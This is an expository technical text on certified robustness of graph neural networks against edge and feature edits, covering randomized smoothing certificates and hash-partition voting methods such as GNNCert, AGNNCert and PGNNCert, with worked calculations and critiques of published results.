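Exact search works only on small networks, and the relaxed bounds need a new derivation for each architecture. Randomized smoothing avoids both limits because it uses only the network's outputs. However, it certifies a different classifier, which runs the network on many randomly altered copies of the given graph and returns the most common class. Editing a few edges of the original graph only slightly changes which copies are likely, so it can't much change how often each class comes up.

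### The procedure

Let $f$ be the trained network, called the base model, and let $\phi(G)$ be a random graph made by applying noise to the edges of $G$. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(G) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(\phi(G)) = c].$$

There are far too many possible noisy graphs to compute these probabilities exactly, so the procedure estimates them:

1. Choose the noise, for instance "delete each edge independently with probability 0.9".
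2. Draw a small batch of noisy graphs, run $f$ on each, and note the most frequent class.
3. Draw a second, larger batch and count how often $f$ predicts that class.
4. Turn the count into a lower bound $p_A$ on the true probability of the class, at a chosen confidence such as 99%. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the probability at which a count this high or higher would occur only 1% of the time.
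5. Find the largest number of edits for which $p_A$ guarantees that the class still wins.

If 9,560 of 10,000 noisy graphs get the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is just above 0.95. With 956 of 1,000, it would be about 0.94. The bound needs a second batch of graphs because the class picked from the first may have been the most frequent there by chance, and reusing that batch would overstate its probability. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, use 1,000 graphs to pick the class and a million to bound its probability.

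The certificate covers the vote $g$, not the base model $f$. If the original graph has 100 edges and each is deleted with probability 0.9, the graph stays intact in only about one of $10^{100}$ draws. The base model can therefore assign a different class to the original graph, or change its answer after a single edit, and the certificate still holds. It applies only to predictions made by the vote.

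### The worst case behind a given vote

Suppose the top class gets at least 95% of the vote on noisy copies of $G$. The certificate assumes nothing else about $f$, so $f$ could predict other classes on any set of noisy graphs with a total probability of up to 5%. After an edit to $G$, some noisy graphs become more likely and others less likely. In the worst case, the graphs on which $f$ predicts another class are those whose probability rises by the largest factor.

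To find this worst case, we sort the noisy graphs $z$ by the ratio $P'(z)/P(z)$, where $P$ is the probability under the original graph and $P'$ is the probability under the edited one. Starting from the highest ratio, we add graphs to a set $S$ until $P(S) = 0.05$, taking only part of the last group if all of it would push $P(S)$ above 0.05. The opposing share after the edit is then at most $P'(S)$.

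This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests, and the proof is short. Let $t$ be the ratio at which the collecting stopped, and let $W$ be any other set with $P(W) \le 0.05$. Then

$$P'(S) - P'(W) = P'(S\setminus W) - P'(W\setminus S) \ \ge\ t\,\big[P(S\setminus W) - P(W\setminus S)\big] \ \ge\ 0,$$

because graphs in $S$ have a ratio of at least $t$ and graphs outside it have a ratio of at most $t$. No base model with this count can lose more votes than the one just constructed. If $P'(S)$ is below one half, the class wins after the edit whatever $f$ is.

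### Deletion noise: six added edges or 21 deleted ones

The calculation is simplest when the noise only deletes edges. Let each edge disappear with probability 0.9, and let $p_A = 0.95$.

Suppose the attacker adds $k$ edges. In a noisy copy of the edited graph, all $k$ new edges disappear with probability $0.9^k$, and what remains is distributed exactly like a noisy copy of the original. In every other copy at least one new edge survives. Such a graph can never arise from the original, so the votes already counted reveal nothing about it, and in the worst case the class loses all of them. It keeps at least

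$$0.9^k \times 0.95,$$

which is 0.505 for $k=6$ and 0.454 for $k=7$. The prediction is safe against six additions.

Now suppose the attacker deletes $k$ edges. This time, the noisy copies of the *original* graph lose those same $k$ edges with probability $0.9^k$, and the copies that do are distributed like noisy copies of the edited graph. At worst, all the opposing votes fall on these copies. The opposing share after the edit is then at most

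$$\frac{0.05}{0.9^k},$$

which is 0.457 for $k=21$ and 0.508 for $k=22$. The prediction is safe against 21 deletions.

If the attacker adds $a$ edges and deletes $d$, and the noise deletes with probability $p$, the condition becomes

$$p^{a}\left(1 - \frac{1-p_A}{p^{d}}\right) > \frac12 .$$

| Edges added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions also covered | 21 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 14 | 10 | 1 |

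Under a threat model with a single budget for all edits, the certified radius is 6, because the attacker can use every edit to add an edge. The table also covers an attacker who replaces five edges (ten edits), but not one who replaces six.

Additions are harder to certify than deletions because they can produce noisy graphs that were not possible copies of the original, and so were not covered by its vote. Every noisy copy of a graph with edges deleted was already a possible copy of the original. A more decisive vote therefore helps mainly against deletions. The certificate covers 37 deletions with $p_A = 0.99$ and 58 with $p_A = 0.999$. The number of additions stays at six even for a unanimous vote, because $0.9^7$ is less than one half.

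A defender often needs the larger number. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that if an attacker may already have changed the graph, the certificate must cover the reverse of those changes. If the attacker inserted edges, it must cover deletions, as in Zügner and Günnemann's certificate for GCNs. A 95% vote on the received graph therefore shows that the clean graph has the same class, as long as the attacker inserted no more than 21 edges. Inserted edges can still make the vote on the received graph less decisive, so that it certifies fewer edits or none.

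### The same continuity argument with a different sample

Smoothing makes any base model continuous in the distribution of a random sample. For every class $c$,

$$\big|\Pr[f(\phi(G))=c] - \Pr[f(\phi(G'))=c]\big| \le d_{TV}\big(\phi(G),\phi(G')\big),$$

so the vote shares have Lipschitz constant 1 in the total variation distance between the noisy graphs. The proof for the sampling distance used the same step, with the $r$-profile in the place of $\phi(G)$.

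Under deletion noise, adding or deleting $k$ edges moves this distribution by $1-0.9^k$. A top share of 0.95 stays above one half as long as $0.95 - (1-0.9^k) > 0.5$, which certifies up to 5 additions or 5 deletions. For the same vote, the Neyman–Pearson argument certifies up to 6 additions or 21 deletions. The deletion limit is higher because the argument also uses the small size of the original opposing share. After deletions, that share can grow only if noisy graphs that already produced opposing votes become more likely.

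The random-ball sampler visits a limited number of nodes, so it usually misses an edit in a large graph without hubs. Edge noise covers the whole graph, and an added edge appears in 10% of the noisy copies regardless of graph size. The smoothing certificate therefore doesn't improve as graphs grow. Hubs don't weaken it either, because an edge between two hubs counts the same as any other.

### Flipping any pair of nodes

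*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses noise that treats edges and absent edges alike. Each pair of nodes stays as it is with probability $\beta$. Otherwise, the noise deletes the edge if there is one and adds one if there isn't.

Only the pairs the attacker edited affect the ratio, since the noise acts identically on all the others. With $\beta = 0.7$ and one edit, the edited pair has its new status in 30% of the noisy copies of the original graph and 70% of the noisy copies of the edited graph. If all the opposing votes come from copies with the new status, their share grows from 0.05 to at most $0.05 \times 0.7/0.3 \approx 0.12$. The same calculation gives 0.47 for four edits and 0.57 for five, so the certified radius is 4 for any mix of additions and deletions.

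With more than two classes, the top class only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, and Wang and colleagues bound both shares of the vote. Under the deletion noise from before, if the top class has at least 45% of the vote and every other class at most 20%, then after two edge additions the top class keeps at least $0.81 \times 0.45 \approx 0.36$ and no rival can exceed $0.81 \times 0.20 + 0.19 \approx 0.35$. The certificate therefore covers two additions without requiring the top class to have a majority.

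Wang and colleagues also prove that their radius is tight. For any set of edits larger than the radius, there is a base model with the same vote bounds whose smoothed version changes its class or ties. No method can therefore certify a larger radius from the vote bounds alone, though the actual network may withstand more edits. A method that also used the network's weights might certify a larger radius.

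In the experiments, the default settings were $\beta=0.7$, 10,000 noisy graphs and 99.9% confidence. The best results used 50,000 noisy graphs:

| Model and data | 5 edits | 10 edits | 15 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN on Cora | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GIN on MUTAG | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the smoothed classifier both classifies correctly and certifies for a given number of edits. The numbers look much better than the radii from exact search, but they need careful interpretation.

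On Cora, both the certificate and the noise cover only edges between the target node and other nodes, although the paper's abstract refers to edges in the graph. A Cora node has four neighbours on average, and flipping 30% of its possible connections adds about 811 random neighbours and keeps fewer than three of the real ones. To certify 15 edits at this noise level, a class needs more than 99.93% of the votes. About half of the test nodes meet this threshold, so their predicted class almost never changed even when random neighbours far outnumbered real ones, and it can hardly depend on which papers they cite.

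The guarantee is vacuous at $\beta = 0.5$ because the noisy connections are completely random whatever the original graph was. Certified accuracy is therefore the same for any number of edits. Wang and colleagues note that the smoothed classifier uses only the node features in this case.

The MUTAG result is also weak because the smoothed GIN does worse than a classifier that always predicts the more common of the two classes. That classifier is right about half the time or more, and no edit can change its answer. The test set has only about 19 molecules, so each one accounts for about five percentage points of accuracy.

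### Separate noise for edges and absent edges

Most real graphs are sparse, so flipping every node pair with the same probability can add far more random edges than there are real ones. In Cora-ML, a flip probability of 1% gives each node about 28 random neighbours, compared with an average of six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two probabilities, $p_-$ for deleting an existing edge and $p_+$ for adding an absent one. The deletion noise above is the special case $p_+ = 0$.

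To compute the certificate for $a$ additions and $d$ deletions, they group the noisy graphs by the number $q$ of edited pairs that the noise has flipped relative to the original graph. All graphs in a group have the same ratio between their probability under the original and under the edited graph:

$$\frac{P}{P'} = \left[\frac{p_+}{1-p_-}\right]^{q-d}\left[\frac{p_-}{1-p_+}\right]^{q-a}.$$

When $p_+ + p_- < 1$, the ratio falls as $q$ rises, so the opposing votes go first to the group in which the noise flipped every edited pair, then to the next. There are $a+d+1$ groups, which makes 21 for twenty edits on a graph of any size. An earlier method for binary data needed up to $n^4$ groups for a graph with $n$ nodes, or about $6\times10^{13}$ for Cora-ML.

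One experiment on Cora-ML used $p_+ = 0.00002$ and $p_- = 0.4$. This noise adds about 79 edges to the whole graph and deletes about 3,200 of its 7,981. It preserves much of the structure but makes additions very hard to certify. An edge that the attacker adds survives in 60% of the noisy copies, but the same edge appears in only 0.002% of noisy copies of the original graph. The top class would therefore need more than 99.998% of the votes to be safe against one addition. Bojchevski and colleagues found additions the hardest case to certify. They attribute this to the low degree of most nodes, which lets an attacker outweigh the real neighbours with a few new ones, but at these settings the noise alone would be enough to make additions hard to certify.

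When the noise only deleted edges, they could certify far more nodes against deletions. A network with PageRank averaging was the most robust to edge changes, followed by the GCN and then the graph attention network. The order reversed for changes to the node features. They concluded that none of these models is really robust, especially against edge changes.

They also compared smoothing with Bojchevski and Günnemann's earlier PageRank certificate, on 50 nodes and for deletions only, because the PageRank certificate took more than 12 hours for additions under a global budget. Smoothing certified significantly more nodes, and its radii count undirected edges, each of which counts as two directed edges in the PageRank method. However, the PageRank method certified the base model and smoothing certified its smoothed version, so the comparison doesn't show which bound is tighter.

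The difference between the two classifiers matters even more on MUTAG. Using exact search, Lu and colleagues found that only two of the 188 molecules kept their class under any two edits. Bojchevski and colleagues report that they could certify a high share of the same molecules with a smoothed GIN. The results are compatible because the smoothed GIN is a different classifier that distinguishes molecules much less finely. Its noise, with $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.4$, adds about 26 random bonds to a typical 18-atom molecule and keeps about 12 of its 20 real ones. The reported share also includes certified predictions that are incorrect.

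### Noise that varies across the graph

Using one flip probability for the whole graph is needlessly conservative if some edges matter more than others. In a molecule, a ring may determine the class while the rest is irrelevant. A certificate for a total number of edits must allow for all of them hitting the ring, so its radius is small even for harmless edits elsewhere. *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification* (Osselin, Kenlay and Dong, 2023) divides the node pairs into regions and gives each region its own flip probability. The certificate then has a separate edit limit for each region.

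To see the benefit with deletion noise, suppose the noise deletes each ring bond with probability 0.3 and every other bond with probability 0.9, and the top class again has at least 95% of the vote. After $k_1$ deletions in the ring and $k_2$ elsewhere, the opposing share is at most $0.05/(0.3^{k_1}\,0.9^{k_2})$. The certificate therefore covers up to 21 deletions outside the ring, or one in the ring and up to ten elsewhere. Uniform noise of 0.9 would cover up to 21 deletions anywhere if the vote stayed at 95%. But a ring of six bonds would then survive intact in only one noisy copy in a million, so a model that has to recognise the ring could hardly reach 95%. With a deletion probability of 0.3 for ring bonds, the ring survives in 12% of the copies.

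The regions can come from domain knowledge or from an estimate of which pairs matter most for the task, but they have to be fixed in advance. The derivation assumes that the noise levels are the same before and after an edit. If software found the rings in the received graph, an attacker could change the regions, and therefore the noise levels, by editing edges, and the derivation would no longer apply.

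Message interception, which Scholten and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the certificate depend on the attacker's distance from the target node. The attacker controls a few nodes and can give them any features. Since information in a message-passing network travels along edges, randomly deleting edges can cut off such a node before its messages reach the target. If each edge is deleted with probability 0.4, a direct neighbour's message gets through in 60% of the noisy copies, and a message from two steps away along a single path gets through in 36%. The attacker can influence only the copies in which a message arrives. If the predicted class has 95% of the vote, an attacker two steps away can therefore reduce its share to no less than 59%, which is still a majority, so the prediction is safe. A direct neighbour could reduce it to 35%.

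This certificate uses more knowledge of the network than the other smoothing certificates, which treat an edit far from the target node the same as one next to it. However, it protects only against manipulated features and assumes the edges stay fixed. An attacker who could also add edges could connect a node they control directly to the target.

### How noise affects accuracy

Stronger noise certifies more edits for the same vote, but it hides more of the graph from the model. The next table again uses deletion noise and a top share of 0.95. The last column shows how often a node with six neighbours loses all of them.

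| Deletion probability | Additions covered | Deletions covered | Copies with no neighbours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 6 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 21 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 12 | 44 | 74% |

The third row shows a problem with the example of six additions. If a node has no neighbours left, a message-passing network has to classify it from its own features. For a node with six neighbours or fewer, this happens in more than half of the noisy copies, and the network gives the same answer in all of those copies. That answer always wins the vote, so the real edges have no effect on the smoothed prediction. The condition for additions requires $p^k$ to be more than one half, so deletion noise can certify $k$ additions only if it is strong enough to make the edges irrelevant at every node with up to $k$ neighbours. In node classification on a sparse graph, a certificate against several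 additions is close to vacuous under this kind of noise. The problem is less severe for nodes with many neighbours and for labels of whole graphs.

Measured accuracy also falls as edge noise increases. Bojchevski and colleagues found this with a GCN on Cora-ML, whereas noise in the node features could improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy without an attack was higher with weaker noise, but certified accuracy then dropped faster as the number of edits grew.

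Training the base model on noisy graphs can avoid part of the loss, because a model trained only on clean graphs doesn't learn to classify the noisy ones used in the vote. In tests by Bojchevski and colleagues with feature noise, this always helped, and one noisy copy per training step worked as well as averaging over up to 100.

### Abstention and the chance of error

If the lower bound on the top share is too small to certify the required number of edits, the system can abstain. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard use of a certificate, in which the system fixes a radius in advance, accepts the prediction if the certificate covers that radius, and abstains otherwise. An attacker may then be unable to produce a wrong certified answer but still able to force an abstention by making the vote less decisive. That can be acceptable for a fraud detector that passes uncertain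 cases to a human, as long as the attacker can't create more cases than people can check.

The certificate can also be wrong by chance, because the sampled votes may overstate the top share. At 99% confidence, this invalidates the bound in at most 1% of cases, or an average of up to ten bounds among 1,000 certified nodes. Most of these would probably do no harm, since that would take both a true share that is too low and a network close to the worst case. An analyst who wants all 1,000 bounds to hold at once with 99% confidence can compute each one at 99.999% confidence. With a million samples, this lowers the bound on a share near 0.95 by less than 0.001.

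The number of samples also limits the radius, because even a unanimous vote doesn't prove a probability of 1. With Wang and colleagues' default settings on Cora, 10,000 identical votes show only that the class has a probability of at least 0.9991. That certifies at most 14 edits, so the result for 15 edits required the larger sample.

The error probability holds only if the attacker can't predict the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues allow the attacker to know the model and its weights, but new noise must be drawn for every query. An attacker who knew the random seed could choose edits that work on the exact copies about to be drawn. Guarantees that hold with certainty require a fixed set of votes instead of a random one.

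### Running costs

Running the base model takes nearly all the computing time. Converting votes into a radius takes almost none, and nodes with the same vote counts have the same radius. For a GCN on Cora-ML with a million noisy graphs, Bojchevski and colleagues needed less than 25 minutes for all test nodes, or 0.54 seconds per node. The time per node is short because each noisy copy of the whole graph provides a vote for every node. In their node classification tests, Wang and colleagues added noise only to the target's own connections, so every target needed its own set of copies.

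The repeated runs take a lot of computation when the model is large. Zargarbashi and colleagues give 2,000 model runs per input as typical and note that most of them are spent on inputs that nobody has attacked. They replace the certificate with a faster test, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and set the threshold using a sample of clean inputs. On the ImageNet image collection, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of the images with 2,000 runs each, while the faster test approved 56% with 51 runs each, 50 of them to choose the label.

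The guarantee that takes less computation is weaker. It limits how often, on average over future inputs, the system approves a prediction that an attack has changed (5% in the ImageNet test). The limit does not apply to any particular input, and the true rate for a given calibration sample can exceed it. The guarantee also requires the calibration inputs to come from the same distribution as the clean test inputs, which is harder to ensure for the nodes of one connected graph than for separate images.

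### Certified accuracy with language-model features

Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, computed certificates using noise that deleted each edge with probability 0.4 and added none. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy graphs and had a confidence level of 95%. They tested networks whose node features come from language models that read each node's text, such as a paper's abstract or a product description. The comparison network used older features, mostly based on word counts.

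The table gives the share of nodes that were classified correctly and certified for at least one deletion, with the mean certified radius in brackets. TAPE uses explanations written by GPT-3.5, while E5-Large and TE3L turn the original text directly into vectors.

| Features | Cora | PubMed | Amazon products | arXiv papers from 2023 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older features | 51% (1.7) | 34% (1.0) | 34% (0.9) | 28% (0.9) |
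| TE3L | 60% (2.1) | 42% (1.1) | 65% (2.0) | 34% (1.0) |
| E5-Large | 64% (2.4) | 68% (2.2) | 70% (2.1) | 46% (1.2) |
| TAPE | 64% (2.3) | 69% (1.9) | 73% (2.0) | 54% (1.1) |

At this noise level, a prediction is certified against one deletion if the top class has more than 80% of the votes, and against two if it has more than 92%. Better features increase the top class's share of the votes because the network can often identify the class from the text when many edges are missing. On PubMed, they double the certified accuracy. This improvement is useful in practice, but it comes from depending less on the edges. A classifier that used only the text would be certified for any number of deletions, but the table doesn't include one.

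The radii are also small compared with the attack in this experiment. Before training, Ma and colleagues altered each graph with Mettack, an attack on the training data, at a budget of 20% of the edges. On Cora that is more than 1,000 edits, while the certificates cover about two deletions on average. The certificates apply to further changes to the altered graph after training, so they can't show that the network would have given the same answers if trained on the clean graph.

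## Certificates from voting over parts of the edge set

Voting over a fixed partition of the edges avoids the small chance of error in smoothing certificates. A hash function sorts the graph's edges into $T$ parts, the model predicts a class from each part separately, and the most common prediction becomes the output. Adding or deleting an edge changes only one part, and so at most one vote. Counting the votes is therefore enough to compute the certificate, which holds even if the attacker knows the hash function.

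### Counting votes

A hash function turns text into a large whole number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. To place the edge between nodes 7 and 12, the method hashes the text "00070012", divides the result by $T$, and uses the remainder to choose the part. Each part keeps all the nodes and their features but only its own edges.

The method assigns each edge to a part based only on the edge's two endpoints. If it instead sorted all the edges and assigned them to parts in turn, deleting the first edge would move every later edge to a different part, and that one edit could change all $T$ votes.

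Suppose voting over 60 parts of the edge set gives class A 41 votes, B 15 and C 4. At worst, an edit turns a vote for A into a vote for B, which cuts A's lead of 26 by 2. After 12 such edits, A still leads by 29 to 27, and after 13 they tie at 28. Ties usually go to the class that comes first in a fixed order, so the certified radius is 13 if A comes before B and 12 if it doesn't.

In general, if class $c$ gets $N_c$ votes and A is the predicted class, the certified radius is

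$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_A - \max_{c\neq A}\left(N_c + \mathbf{1}[c<A]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c<A]$ is 1 if $c$ wins ties against A and 0 otherwise. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most $T/2$ edits.

*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to graph classification. The formula in its main theorem is slightly different and gives 13 in the example even when B wins ties. The proof in the appendix has the correct condition, so an implementation should follow the proof.

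The vote counts alone can't certify a larger radius, because the prediction would change for some base model with the same counts. The worst case occurs only when every edit falls in a different part. Two edits in the same part can change only one vote, but an attacker who knows the hash can choose edits that fall in different parts.

### GNNCert and smoothing on whole graphs

Xia and colleagues tested GNNCert with 30 parts and a GIN as the base model. They trained the GIN on parts of the training graphs so that it learned to classify such sparse inputs. They compared GNNCert with three smoothing methods on eight data sets, using 1,000 noisy graphs per prediction and 99.9% confidence for smoothing. GNNCert had higher certified accuracy than the smoothing methods in most cases. On MUTAG, it classified 92% of the test molecules correctly and certified those predictions against one edit. It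 processed the test set in 8 seconds, while the smoothing methods took 25 to 48 seconds.

The comparison's settings put smoothing at a disadvantage. The methods of Wang and colleagues and of Bojchevski and colleagues both used noise that flips each pair of nodes with probability 0.3. By the calculation in the previous section, even a unanimous vote among 1,000 such graphs certifies at most nine edits, while 30 parts can certify up to 15. The comparison covered budgets up to 16, so both smoothing methods could only score zero at budgets above nine. Setting the two flip probabilities equal also removed the main advantage of the method by Bojchevski and colleagues.

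The MUTAG result is also weak evidence of how well the model uses bonds. A MUTAG molecule has about 20 bonds, so about half of the 30 parts contain none. Each of these empty parts consists of the same unconnected atoms, so the base model gives them all the same vote. The 92% therefore depends heavily on how well the atoms alone predict the class, which Xia and colleagues don't report.

Splitting the graph also lowers accuracy. Without any attack, GNNCert was at most 3 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary GIN on six of the data sets. On the other two, REDDIT-B and NCI1, the gap was up to 15 points.

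### Changed nodes and features

Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, extended the method to node classification and to attackers who can also add nodes, delete nodes or change features. They divide the graph either by edge, as described above, or by node. The node-based division replaces every undirected edge with two directed edges, one in each direction, and assigns each directed edge to a part by hashing its sending node. Each node therefore sends messages in only one part.

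| Change after training | Votes it can alter, edge-based | Votes it can alter, node-based |
|---|---|---|
| One edge edit | 1 | 1 |
| Adding or deleting a node with $m$ edges | $m$ | 1 |
| Changing the features of a node with $d$ neighbours | $d$ | 1 |

The edge-based numbers hold because an isolated node can't influence any other node in a message-passing network. A new node with $m$ edges is isolated in all but at most $m$ parts, so it can change at most $m$ votes. This guarantee is useless if the attacker can create an account with thousands of links, but under the node-based division that account can still change only one vote. Neither guarantee covers changes to the features of the node being classified, which would affect every part.

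Under the node-based division, an edge edit between $u$ and $v$ can change two parts, but at most one vote for any given node. In the part where $u$ sends messages, $v$ gains or loses a message but can't pass the change on, because $v$ sends in a different part. The edit can therefore change only the vote for $v$ in that part, and only the vote for $u$ in the other. If both nodes send in the same part, only that part changes. This argument requires that a node's messages don't depend on how many neighbours receive them. If a GCN scales messages by that number, one edit can change two votes for a common neighbour of $u$ and $v$.

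When the task is to label whole graphs, the readout for each part must also leave out some nodes. Otherwise, a changed node would affect the result in every part, even if it sent no messages there.

Li and Wang reported certified accuracy of about 70% for 200 changes in node classification and about 60% for 10 changes in graph classification. They also compared AGNNCert with Bi-RS, a smoothing method that defends against attackers who add nodes with up to five edges each. The edge-based version of AGNNCert certified about as many nodes as Bi-RS, and the node-based version certified many more. Certifying the Cora-ML test nodes took about 7 seconds with AGNNCert and 1,658 seconds with Bi-RS, which used 50,000 noisy graphs.

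For edge edits to whole graphs, the edge-based version of AGNNCert is identical to GNNCert, and the node-based version performed similarly. AGNNCert does better when the attacker can change both edges and features, because GNNCert then has to combine every part of the edges with every part of the features, and one edit affects many of the combinations. On PROTEINS, GNNCert could certify at most 7 changes, compared with 15 for AGNNCert.

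### What 200 certified edits mean for a paper with six links

The 70% for 200 changes does not by itself show a large improvement over the smoothed GCN of Wang and colleagues, which had a certified accuracy of 0.49 for 15 edits on Cora. Certifying 200 edits takes at least 400 parts. A paper in Cora with six citation links has edges in at most six of them. In the other 394 or more it is isolated, and the network classifies it from its own features. The same trained model votes in every part, so these 394 or more votes are identical. Their class wins by at least 394 to 6, which certifies at least 193 edits whatever the network has learned.

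By the same calculation, certifying any number $k$ of edits takes at least $2k$ parts. A node with fewer than $k$ neighbours is therefore isolated in more than half of the parts, and its edges can't affect the result. This applies to both divisions, because under the node-based division a node receives messages in no more parts than it has neighbours. It doesn't apply if the features encode the node's degree or if a layer averages over the whole graph. Certificates against additions under deletion noise had the same problem.

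Nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than six neighbours on average, so AGNNCert with hundreds of parts is nearly the same as a network that ignores edges. Li and Wang report an accuracy of 70% without an attack, compared with 73% for an ordinary GCN. They don't compare AGNNCert with a network that ignores edges.

The certificate can be more informative on denser graphs. Li and Wang also tested a network of 2.4 million Amazon products with about 50 neighbours each on average. With 80 parts, the edges can influence the vote for any product with at least 40 neighbours. Accuracy fell from 72% to 68%, and a prediction took about 100 times as long.

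### Edits to the training data

GNNCert and AGNNCert assume that the attacker has not changed the training data. Both use one trained model for all parts, so an altered training edge that changes the model can change every vote.

A certificate for training-time edits therefore needs a separate model for each part, trained only on that part. An edit then changes one part, one model and at most one vote. Training must also be deterministic, with fixed random seeds, or the models trained on unchanged parts could also change. Levine and Feizi developed this approach for image classification. With the CIFAR-10 image collection split into 1,000 parts, it reached a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 changed labels.

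Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to graphs with PGNNCert, in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*. For graph classification, PGNNCert uses the same hash to divide every training graph into parts, then trains the first model on the first part of each graph, the second on the second part, and so on. Each edit therefore changes at most one vote, even if the attacker edits several training graphs.

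Under the node-based division, an edge edit to the training data can change two votes on any given node in node classification, because it alters the training data of two models and either may then vote differently on any node. An edit at test time could also alter two parts, but it could change only one vote for any given node. In graph classification, an edit to the training data can still change only one vote, because each part leaves out the nodes that belong to other parts.

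The next table shows certified accuracy for two sets of protein graphs. Bagging, the comparison method, trains many models on random samples of the training graphs.

| Data set | Method | No edits | 5 edits | 10 edits | 15 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | Bagging | 0.756 | 0.205 | 0 | 0 |
| PROTEINS | PGNNCert, edge-based | 0.744 | 0.518 | 0.260 | 0 |
| PROTEINS | PGNNCert, node-based | 0.778 | 0.474 | 0.102 | 0 |
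| DD | Bagging | 0.785 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | PGNNCert, edge-based | 0.792 | 0.578 | 0.330 | 0.063 |
| DD | PGNNCert, node-based | 0.771 | 0.344 | 0.006 | 0 |

PGNNCert clearly beats Bagging, and the edge-based division does better against edge edits. But both data sets have only two classes, so always predicting the more common one gives a certified accuracy of at least one half. Only two results for five or more edits are above one half, both for the edge-based division at five edits.

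For node classification on Cora-ML, Li and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 58.8% at a perturbation size of 25, using the node-based division into 60 parts. Each edge edit adds 2 to the perturbation size, so the result covers 12 edge edits.

### Parts with almost no edges

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tested whether such certificates are better than ignoring the edges. On their version of Cora-ML, a GCN trained on the whole graph was 78.8% accurate and a network that doesn't use edges was 74.0% accurate. Edge changes can't affect the second network, so its certified accuracy is 74.0% at any budget, and the voting method is useful only at budgets where its certified accuracy is higher.

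That is difficult because large budgets require many parts, which leaves few edges in each part. The numbers below follow from the graph's 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges.

| Parts | Most edits a vote can certify | Edges per part | Average neighbours per node in a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 798 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 15 | 266 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 25 | 160 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 50 | 80 | 0.06 |
| 800 | 400 | 10 | 0.007 |

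Gosch and colleagues found that splitting the edge set into more than about 50 parts leaves virtually no connections in each part. With about 30 parts or more, the vote was less accurate than the network without edges, even when there was no attack. They also ran PGNNCert's published code with 60 parts, and its certified accuracy was below that of the network without edges on every data set they tried.

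Their remedy, called ST-GPA, gives each part new edges that a model predicts:

1. Train a GCN on the part's own edges, with all node features and training labels.
2. Connect the pairs of nodes that this GCN most confidently places in the same class. The number of new edges is a tuning parameter and can be up to 20 times the number in the original graph.
3. Train a second GCN on the enlarged part and use its prediction as the vote.

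All three steps use only one part's edges, so an edit still changes at most one vote.

With 800 parts, accuracy without an attack rose to about 76% for three architectures. On Cora-ML and PubMed, certified accuracy fell much more slowly with the added edges than without them as the budget grew, and it stayed above that of the network without edges for part of the range.

It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the real graph. With 800 parts, each model for Cora-ML receives about 10 of the 7,981 real edges. Nearly all the other edges it uses are predicted from features and labels. The same procedure could start with no real edges, and then no edge edit could change the result. Gosch and colleagues compare ST-GPA with an ordinary network that ignores edges and so lacks the predicted ones. A comparison with a version of ST-GPA that uses only predicted edges would show whether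 the few real edges in each part contribute anything.

An attacker may also change training labels. The same vote works if the hash distributes the labels among the parts, but labels are even scarcer than edges. With 80 parts of Cora-ML, each model gets about 10 labels for seven classes, and accuracy fell to about 40%. ST-GPA adds labels by first spreading the known ones along the edges, then training a GCN and using its most confident predictions as further labels. Beyond about 100 parts, some parts have no labels and training fails. Certifying against edge and label changes together is harder still. On the smaller data sets, Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten parts and could certify hardly any predictions against even one change.

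Predicted edges help only if linked nodes usually belong to the same class, a property called homophily. On synthetic graphs, the method started to help when 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when the share was above 70%. In Cora, the share is 81%. In a fraud network where fraudsters mostly link to honest users, the added edges could be misleading.

Training also takes longer on larger graphs. With as many edges added as the original graph had, training took 1.9 seconds per part on Cora-ML and 68 seconds on ogbn-arxiv, a citation network with 169,343 papers. Training 800 parts one after another would take about 25 minutes on Cora-ML and 15 hours on ogbn-arxiv. The settings that work best often add many more edges, and Gosch and colleagues say the structure certificate doesn't scale to graphs as large as ogbn-arxiv.

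Nobody knows how much the certificates understate the true robustness. Gosch and colleagues tested the vote on harmful edges that an attack had found for an ordinary GCN, and accuracy barely fell. This is weak evidence of robustness because the attack did not take the vote into account. Gosch and colleagues know of no attack designed for this kind of vote.

### Choosing the hash and the number of parts

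In *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) require the hash to be deterministic and independent of the graph's edges. They also point out that the vote depends on how the nodes are numbered, whereas an ordinary graph neural network gives the same answer for any numbering. An attacker who supplies the graph as a file can renumber the nodes without editing an edge, which may move every edge to another part and change every vote. The certificate doesn't cover this, so the node numbers must be ones the attacker can't influence, such as account numbers issued by the platform.

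Li and Wang describe a similar problem with graphs made from code. A programmer can rewrite the code so that it does the same thing but produces a graph with different node numbers and many different edges.

Gosch and colleagues hash the features of an edge's two endpoints rather than the node numbers. Renumbering the nodes then has no effect, but an attacker who can change one node's features can move all of that node's edges to other parts, so the certificate is valid only if the features can be trusted.

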